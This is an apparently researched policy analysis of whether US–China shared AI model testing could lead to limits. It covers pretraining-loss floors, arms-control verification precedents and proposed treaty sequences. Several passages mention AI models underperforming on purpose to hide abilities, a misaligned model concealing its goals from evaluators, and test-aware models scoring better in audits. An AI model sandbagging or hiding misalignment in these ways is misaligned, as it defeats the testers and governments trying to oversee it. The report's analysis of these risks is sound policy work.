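| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

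A floor of 0.90, or any other between 0.876 and 0.902, would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Among Anthropic's recent models, a floor of 0.24 on the company's scale would have barred the August internal model and allowed Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher.

Still, the recent Claude models with lower losses mostly have higher scores, so loss has some use as a warning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak, which is the evidence that a limit on capability needs.

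The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan here. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A floor on loss set just below GPT-4's would have allowed most of that period's progress. By contrast, according to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in capability scores.

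An independent analysis gives an idea of how much a floor would slow things down. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, collected 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a straight-line relationship that predicts a model's score on the public Epoch index from its loss and its release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a cap on loss would have left

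6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

of the progress in place, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models. It may also understate what would happen under a real cap, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, it could change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of training, or add a second training objective. Neither change would necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a good loss. But a company would have to make its product worse, or lie about it, to score badly on a broad capability index.

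*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case of how a capable model can have a high measured loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from honest engineering. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons and raise its measured loss as a side effect.

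The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through similar later training. The model with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, and the one with the strongest scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the best-scoring model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

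OpenAI reasonably replies that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but the two companies disagree about which danger is greater, and four audit scores aren't enough to settle it.

### Whether rivals could check a loss limit

Anthropic's losses of around 0.24 and OpenAI's of around 0.76 don't show that Anthropic is far ahead, because each company measures on its own data and in its own units. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.64, so a shared rule against losses below 0.70 would bar only the second model.

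Testers can solve this problem fairly easily by dividing the total by the number of characters, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset without much trouble. A loss test would also suit the secure methods engineers have developed for rivals, because the machine needs to release only one number and nobody has to interpret the model's answers.

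Getting the right model is harder. Loss describes the model at the end of pretraining, but companies normally sell a version that has had months of further training. The testers would need the earlier version and proof that the finished model came from it. To rule out gaming, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model briefly to reveal anything the company had hidden. Both countries would be extremely reluctant to give each other this access.

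The United States would have a head start here too, because anyone can measure the loss of a pretrained model with published weights, as Ivanov did.

Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which matters more between states than between companies. A floor on loss doesn't stop researchers from discovering better training methods, only from using them in a large run. The unused methods pile up, and a government that abandoned the agreement could apply them all at once. Spies could also steal them. They still support a loss limit because they think even a temporary delay is worth having, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on training methods, a restriction that no test of a finished model could check.

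Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measurements: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check these measurements for models that outsiders can't access. Such evaluators are only starting work. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

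Kaplan's checks could work reasonably well among American companies. It is much harder to imagine a Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic, or an American one with the same access to DeepSeek. The two governments might agree to a narrower exchange, in which each measured the loss of the other's declared models on a shared text inside a secure facility. They would learn roughly how far pretraining had advanced in those models, but the tests would miss improvements from later training and any undeclared models.

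## Cases in arms control where inspection came before limits

Between 1976 and 1994, rival governments or their scientists tried at least four times to build trust through shared measurement or inspection. Three efforts concerned nuclear tests, and the fourth biological laboratories.

Some limits already existed in every case. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because nobody yet had a satisfactory way to verify a ban on them (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). In 1974 the two superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The questions still open in the 1980s were whether to ratify that treaty and whether to ban testing altogether.

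### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk, 1986

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. They wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. In July, American scientists placed about a dozen instruments in the hills near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) described this as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

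The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. They could still measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which outsiders needed to know to estimate the size of Soviet tests. The teams planned to put better instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect explosions as small as a few tons. In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions to demonstrate how sensitive the stations were.

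By admitting the Americans, the Soviet government opened a secret region and made it harder to hide a small test there. But according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the American government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method Washington preferred. The Soviets did not accept. NRDC thought the administration was using the visas to steer them towards better verification of the 1974 treaty and away from a ban on testing.

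The project had some political effect. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, and NRDC reports that the project had persuaded important moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. But Congress dropped the measure two months later. NRDC had an interest in emphasising its influence, though Amramina and Pilipenko, writing in Russian about the Soviet side, also credit the project with getting stalled talks moving. The project led to more monitoring, including a joint programme with plans for about 20 stations, but not directly to a limit.

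### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The two governments had observed the 150-kiloton limit since 1976 without ratifying it, and they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was complying. Seismologists estimated the yield of an explosion, *q*, from its seismic magnitude, *M*, using

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where *A* and *B* are constants derived from past tests. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks larger from a distance. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the formula based on Nevada gave 300 kilotons.

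*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American officials adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The treaty called for the two sides to exchange the yields of some past tests after ratification, which would have helped settle the argument. The United States did not seek ratification, partly because it distrusted its yield estimates, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

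At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield.

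CORRTEX doesn't require anyone to look inside the bomb, which mattered because both sides wanted to protect their weapon designs. But it requires precise information about where the bomb and the cable are. Near the 150-kiloton limit, a one-metre error in the distance between them changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons, so the hosts had to disclose more to get a more accurate result. The hosts did cooperate. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviets let the American team bring its own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk.

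The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX, their preferred method, reportedly measured 155–163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet news agency said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. Both results were compatible with compliance, since CORRTEX was accurate only to within a factor of about 1.3. A reading of 163 could come from an explosion of about 125 to 212 kilotons.

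Ringdal and colleagues report that a Norwegian seismic station gave the Soviet explosion a magnitude of 6.9, compared with 5.1 for the Nevada explosion, although the yields were similar. Measurements of a different type of seismic wave, which Norwegian scientists had already used to study Soviet tests, gave a yield estimate consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

The two governments then finished negotiating detailed verification rules, and the US Senate approved ratification on 25 September 1990. The experiment came 12 years after the two sides began observing the limit, and it helped them ratify a restriction that had never constrained them much. American officials had considered caps of 75 and 100 kilotons before settling on 150, probably because this would interfere least with the US weapons programme. Both countries were also free to test larger warheads until the limit took effect in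 1976.

*Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the project with making ratification possible. It quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. But in a statement on the day of the Nevada test, published by the Reagan Library (1988), President Reagan insisted that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

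Van der Vink and Paine argue that some American officials used the experiment to delay a complete ban. Verifying a complete ban requires detecting secret tests, which CORRTEX can't do because it works only if inspectors know about an explosion in advance and can drill a hole beside it. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for NRDC, so both had reasons to favour seismic methods. But their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, an opponent of the ban who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon. He wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it would hold off demands for a ban.

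### Two decades of seismic experts

In 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and proposed a worldwide network of around 170 or 180 posts to monitor a nuclear test ban, but nobody built it. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes a technical conference in the late 1950s where Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over what instruments could do and how to interpret the data.

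According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two Swedish researchers had concluded by the 1970s that occasional meetings would not produce a working system. Sweden proposed a standing Group of Scientific Experts, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set it up on 22 July 1976. The group worked out how to exchange seismic data and then tested its methods in three global exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | What they tried |
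|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Exchanging basic readings and analysing them at three centres |
| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Adding full recordings, with four centres |
| January 1995–early 2000 | 60 countries by the end | Running a prototype of the treaty's system, with one centre |

The exercises mainly used natural earthquakes, so no government had to admit inspectors to a weapons site. Some governments were still cautious about sharing data. The group distinguished between brief summaries of a signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and the full recordings. The difference resembles that between a model's test score and the complete record of its answers. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move slowly until July 1986, when the Soviet ambassador proposed much wider use of full recordings. Soviet experts also began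 attending technical workshops outside Geneva for the first time in many years.

The group learned some practical lessons, including that one data centre would work better than several. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, with instructions to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. The negotiators relied heavily on the group's designs for the monitoring network. The conference failed to reach consensus on the treaty in August 1996, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. By late 2021 the network's operators had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities, and the network had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

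This is the clearest example of a new limit following work on verification. But the experts had worked for more than 17 years before the negotiations began, and political changes largely explain the timing. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, and Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing by the end of 1992. The experts' preparation probably sped up the negotiations once governments wanted a treaty.

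Some doubts about verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty remained. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Corden lists the difficulty of verifying it among the senators' concerns. In October 2023, as Russia prepared to withdraw its ratification, a senior Russian legislator said of an American underground experiment, "We do not know what exactly the Americans have blown up underground," according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries and still had not entered into force in September 2026, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

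### Visits to biological sites, 1992–1994

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built a very large weapons programme anyway, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. That September, the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Visits to Russian sites would come first, then comparable visits to American and British ones. A working group would consider visits to military sites.

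American and British teams visited several Russian civilian sites, and in early 1994 Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The companies worried about losing trade secrets, and the Russian military did not want outsiders in its laboratories. The Western visitors saw more production capacity than civilian needs could easily explain. But a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so the visitors could not tell from the equipment alone what its owners intended.

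The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits stopped without producing a new limit. A separate international effort to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | Measurable quantity | Agreed instrument | Equal exposure | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
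| Semipalatinsk stations | Ground motion | Seismometers | No, because of the visa dispute | Soviet support, American resistance |
| 1988 experiment | Yield in kilotons | Each side's own method, used on the same explosions | Yes, one explosion each | Enough to ratify an old limit |
| Expert group | Ground motion | Shared standards, after long trials | Fairly equal | Strong only from the early 1990s |
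| Biological visits | None that showed intent | None that could settle the question | Partial, with no military sites | Too weak to open military sites |

It helped that Washington and Moscow could both measure the yield of a nuclear test in kilotons. They still argued about yields for more than a decade, but each knew what evidence would change its mind. An explosion of known size could show how far off the other side's estimates were. The biological inspectors had no equivalent, because measuring a fermenter can't show what its owner plans to do with it.

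An agreed instrument turned out to be less important than it might seem. In 1988 neither side had to give up its own method, because both could measure the same explosion and compare the answers. Having several methods also made the estimates more accurate. If *Z* independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of *K*, their combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of

F = K^(1/√Z)

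Three methods that could each be wrong by a factor of 2 would together be wrong by a factor of only about 1.5.

Because both governments were equally exposed, each could more easily justify letting the other in. The visits to biological facilities were formally reciprocal, but Russia had just admitted to a forbidden programme and had to receive visitors first. This probably made the visits feel more like an investigation than an exchange.

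Political will seems to explain most of the difference in what followed. The Semipalatinsk project had a good instrument and something to measure, but the American government did not want a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine also point to a conflict of interest, because the American institutions that judged whether a ban could be verified opposed further restrictions. Better measurements were unlikely to persuade them. Four cases can't prove this, particularly since Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in the Soviet Union helped three of them. Still, the first three conditions mostly determined whether inspection worked, while political will determined whether governments used it to reach a limit.

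### How AI models differ from bombs and laboratories

Baker and colleagues find arms control encouraging because it shows that rivals can cooperate when they share an extreme risk. They note that deep and fairly quick international cooperation followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that an AI disaster or near miss might have a similar effect. This comparison is about political will and doesn't depend on AI models resembling bombs.

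In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. If so, a country could give up far more by limiting AI than it did by accepting the 150-kiloton cap, which didn't restrict anything its hospitals or factories needed. This is a strong objection to limits on general capability. It applies less to a rule against releasing models that help novices make pathogens, because that rule would leave most useful applications alone.

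Measurement is harder for AI, since a model's score depends on the tools and effort of the people testing it. But testers could borrow the idea of calibration. If American and Chinese teams both tested the same open-weight model, any difference between their scores would reveal something about their methods. They could account for this when testing each other's unreleased models.

A developer can also influence a measurement in ways that a bomb-maker mostly can't, such as by training a model to hide an ability. With the older seismic methods, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and a government planning to cheat could not choose which way the error would go. The nearest nuclear equivalent to hiding an ability is muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. Seismologists could predict from physics that muffling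 would work less well at high frequencies, and small explosions in Sweden in 2000 and 2001 confirmed it. Nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how AI models underperform on purpose.

This also makes combining several tests less useful. The formula for combining seismic methods assumes that their errors are independent, but a model that hides its knowledge of biology might do so in every biology test. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including chip security, network monitoring and whistleblowers. These layers are less likely to all fail for the same reason, though some of the technology they require does not yet exist.

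Instruments all over the world can detect a large underground explosion, whether or not the country responsible has agreed to an inspection. Training a model produces no such signal, so AI testers depend much more on the host's consent. Baker and colleagues note that under an existing nuclear agreement, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But if there is no limit on AI yet, a government can refuse a test without breaking any rule.

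AI also changes much faster. The main design that the seismic experts presented in 1978 was still the basis of the monitoring system countries built after 1996. Explosions had not changed, and computers had improved the system. A dangerous-capability test can become too easy within a year or two, so governments that spent 17 years perfecting one would have a test for obsolete models.

In many ways, AI developers seem more like the drug companies in the biological visits than like nuclear weapons laboratories. They are mostly private and have valuable trade secrets, and the same product can help or harm people. But a model is easier to re-examine than a laboratory, where staff can clean up or move equipment before visitors arrive. Testers who keep an exact copy of a model can repeat the same test on it months later.

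## Whether shared testing would lead to limits

In the arms control cases, inspection helped governments reach limits they already wanted but achieved little otherwise. Anyone who wants the United States and China to start with testing therefore has to explain how it would make the two governments more willing to accept limits, or at least better prepared if something else changed their minds.

### Six steps from methods to limits

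Few people have called for the whole of the following sequence, but it is roughly what an advocate of testing first would need.

1. The two governments exchange methods for testing models. They need little more than a meeting between people who understand the tests. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that there can be a fine line between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it. Sheehan would probably still share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. If officials judged too many techniques to be on the wrong side of that line, the talks would stay general.
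2. Each side runs the same tests on its own models at home and reports the results. This requires agreed tests and scoring rules from the first step. It could stall because neither side can check the other's scores.
3. Both sides test the same published models to calibrate their methods. This step could run short of useful models. The best American models are already closed, and MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed too.
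4. Each side tests the other's unreleased models. By now the testers should know how to interpret each other's scores, but they also need a secure room and a Chinese institution with the authority to take part. Either government could still refuse or withdraw access.
5. The governments agree on capability thresholds, using the earlier results to see where current models stand and how much scores vary. They could get stuck on definitions. Kimmel notes that words like "secure" and "controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners.
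6. The governments agree on limits that apply when a model crosses a threshold, such as a delayed release or a pause in training. They need the thresholds, proof of which model the testers examined and some way to look for undeclared models. The likeliest time for this to fail is when one country's leading company is about to cross.

The Asia Society warns that if neither country has agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the two presidents will produce "a channel rather than a process". Shared testing would then not lead to limits on AI development.

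The first three steps ask little of either government, so completing them says little about the rest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the first three has a 95% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, and each of the last three has a 50% chance. The chance of reaching a limit is then

0.95³ × 0.5³ ≈ 11%

Making the first three steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 12.5%. But if experience with the early steps raised the chance of each later step from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would be about 19%. The case for testing first therefore depends mostly on whether early cooperation makes the later steps more likely.

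Shared testing might lead to limits by giving officials evidence they couldn't easily dismiss. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses this hope: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." If Chinese and American testers both watched a model help a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen, neither government could easily treat the finding as the other's propaganda, though that wouldn't guarantee that either would stop developing such models.

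### Pauses that a test result would trigger

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) was an early proposal to connect tests with limits. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would study the capability, take precautions and resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

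Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organise this: voluntary action under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, and a law. The shared auditor is closest to mutual evaluation, because one tester would examine several competitors' models. Rival states would have trouble finding an auditor they both trusted, so they might have to test each other.

The scheme makes competitors pause as well because a company that stops alone falls behind. The United States and China would dispute whether this was fair. While American models are ahead, an American model would usually trigger the pause, and Chinese developers would have to stop work because of an ability their own models lacked. Beijing would probably want its companies to be free to continue until their own models reached the threshold. Washington would object that this let them catch up.

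Companies have since adopted a weaker version, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer would strengthen its security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time, but could continue development.

Some promises go further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that says it will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and the company can't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" leaves a large loophole, because once a Chinese company had released a model that enabled the same scenario, the promise would arguably no longer apply to an American model. In a race between two countries, companies could use each dangerous release to justify the next. A joint agreement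 would need thresholds that don't depend on what other models can do.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* extends the idea to states. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once safety institutes decided that AI had come too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) develops this into a treaty with two stages. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits. The institutes would use these audits to decide whether the risk was unacceptable, and could pause the developers' work if it was.

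This avoids using compute as a direct measure of danger. But it gives the institutes far more power than they have now, and China has no single institute that could exercise it. An American institute that ordered OpenAI to stop because of a Chinese test would also need the president's support.

### What the main proposals would do first

MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to start by exchanging methods and, for now, do little more. Technical experts would meet regularly to share ways of dealing with hacking, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure, without either side giving something up in return. The talks might "eventually" cover release restrictions, after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep any attempt at international regulation separate from these talks.

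Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would act for its own reasons and learn from the other, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. American officials wouldn't have to believe Chinese promises, because in a long technical discussion they could often tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk.

This approach suits testing well, because a country benefits from knowing what its own models can do whether or not its rival tests, but it works much less well for limits that would slow a country's AI development. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this reason for refusing such a limit: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If each government refuses to slow down because it expects the other to continue, they have to bargain at some point. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may not be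 enough.

MacCarthy and Schonander criticise Chris McGuire, a former official who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, for wanting the dialogue to produce limits on both countries. This somewhat misstates his position. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that an effective agreement is unattainable while Beijing thinks it can catch up. He would hold narrow safety talks and meanwhile tighten export controls, hoping to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China might then accept mutual limits because it would fear American AI more than restrictions. Domino Theory reports that McGuire also thinks a larger lead would let the United States write the rules it prefers and then push China to adopt them.

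The incentive McGuire describes is plausible, but a policy of maximising the American lead would make the early steps harder. Chinese officials who knew of it would have more reason to regard American testers as spies. It is also unclear why the United States would accept more than the "modest" limits McGuire mentions if it had a two-year lead.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) would discuss a slower pace immediately. Before the September talks, the think tank proposed five outcomes:

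- a channel for urgent warnings;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down;
- a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions;
- a joint declaration that both countries should share research on controlling AI;
- a statement by the two presidents.

The governments later agreed on the channel but announced no definition of a threat that would justify slowing down.

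The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the two sides to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition. The think tank also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which is close to the order considered here of testing first and limits afterwards. The proposal doesn't establish that Beijing would open its models to American testers, but it gives American officials an obvious reason to ask whether it would.

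In a separate article from the one with Schonander, MacCarthy proposes a way to limit releases without a treaty. A neutral technical body would write standards on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would certify models against them. American law would require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to refuse uncertified foreign models, including open-weight ones. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would then have a commercial reason to submit its model for certification.

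That incentive could work for companies with many foreign customers. But it wouldn't stop a developer from publishing an uncertified model on a Chinese site, where anyone could copy it. Beijing would also have to accept the standards body as neutral, which seems unlikely if the body's certificates mainly controlled access to the American market.

Plan A starts much later in the sequence. In this scenario, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, pause all new training and then negotiate for a long time. Training resumes once companies have agreed to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would let each other's auditors into their data centres and together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities.

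By the scenario's estimates, the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The monitoring equipment would take an estimated one to two years to develop. Tests would matter mainly after the pause, when officials were deciding how far to raise the ceiling.

Kimmel doubts that China would offer the transparency such a deal requires, and thinks China may see it as covert containment. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him.

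Britain's plan is broader but less demanding. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which includes both China and the United States. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None of these is a limit on development. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

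The compact could help with common tests, since Britain's institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But it looks unlikely to lead to limits for now, because all the G20's members backed the United States' preference for existing regulators over new ones in September, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

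### Testing as a substitute for limits

Kimmel observes that both governments may have reasons to hold talks without acting on them. Talks give them something to announce after a difficult summit, make them look responsible and can delay binding rules. A testing programme would serve these purposes better, because officials could point to real work. Some American officials used the joint measurement of nuclear explosions in 1988 for much the same purposes.

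Advocates of shared testing can reply that there is no limit for testing to replace. They can add that refusing to test wouldn't bring a pause any closer, since Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports. This is a good answer at present, but it would be weaker after a serious accident, when legislators might be ready to act and officials could ask them to wait for the next round of test results.

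The governments could reduce this danger by attaching a small obligation to the first tests. If testers found a dangerous capability, ministers might have to meet within 30 days and announce their decision, even if it was to do nothing. This would fall well short of a limit, but it would make a bad result harder to ignore.

### What the lagging side would learn

Test results might show Chinese leaders that China is further behind than they had thought. Kimmel's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that a bad result might make China race harder, but McGuire expects a wide and growing gap to bring China to negotiate. Astral Codex Ten adds that China has a reason to agree because the side losing a race gains from an enforced tie.

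Whether a limit produces a tie depends on its form. Suppose China is eight months behind. If both countries have to stop at the same capability ceiling, the United States reaches it first and China catches up eight months later. If both stop training for a year, China is still eight months behind when they resume. So a government that learned it was behind would have reason to prefer a ceiling, and the leader a pause. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a fourfold difference in capability and a 24-month lead is a 64-fold difference, so the choice between a ceiling and a pause would matter far more if McGuire's policy succeeded.

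Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the discovery that one country is ahead leads directly to limits. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China, the lagging side, demands inspections and threatens war unless development slows. The two governments agree on checks that apply mostly to the United States, perhaps with China receiving access to older models or a share of the economic benefits. The threat of war makes this an alarming route to an agreement, but the scenario shows that learning of a rival's lead needn't end talks.

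The objection is also weaker because much of the gap between American and Chinese models is already public. Chinese developers can already compare their models with released American ones. A mutual test would add information about unreleased models, which might show that the United States is a few months further ahead. That is probably a reason to report only whether a model crossed a danger threshold, not its exact score.

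### Approval for models that aren't safe

A company whose model had passed a foreign government's tests would want to say so. Customers might take this as proof of safety, although the testers had only failed to find a danger. PauseAI, a campaign for halting frontier development, warns that model evaluations aren't enough on their own. One reason, which Kokotajlo gives in the interview, is that a capable but misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. A clean result could then reassure both governments about the kind of model they should fear most.

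The reply is that companies release models anyway, often with only their own assurances, and a second tester with different interests might catch something they missed. The risk of false approval depends a good deal on what consequences the agreement attaches to a result. If the only consequence is a delay after a dangerous finding, a company gains little official benefit from passing. The objection applies more strongly to MacCarthy's certificates, because a developer needs a good result to enter the market and everyone will read the certificate as permission.

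The two governments could also forbid companies from advertising the results, but the public would then learn less about the models it uses. A fixed statement of what the testers tried and for how long, with an expiry date, seems like a better compromise.

### Whether there is enough time

The following schedule is only a rough guess. It allows one to two years for mutual tests before release. The Asia Society similarly estimates that China would need at least that long to concentrate testing in a few empowered institutions. A secure facility could take longer.

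| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods | 6 months | 12 months |
| Run the same tests at home | 3 months | 6 months |
| Test published models | 3 months | 6 months |
| Test each other's unreleased models | 12 months | 24 months |
| Agree on thresholds | 6 months | 12 months |
| Agree on limits | 6 months | 12 months |
| Total, one step at a time | 36 months | 72 months |

If the two governments began in January 2027 and took the steps one at a time, they would have a limit between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032. They could halve that time by having experts exchange methods and test published models while others prepare the secure facility and negotiate thresholds. The limit would then be in place between the middle of 2028 and the end of 2029.

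Some forecasters think that would be too late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Only the fastest overlapping schedule would finish before then. The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors think AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, every version of the schedule would finish too late.

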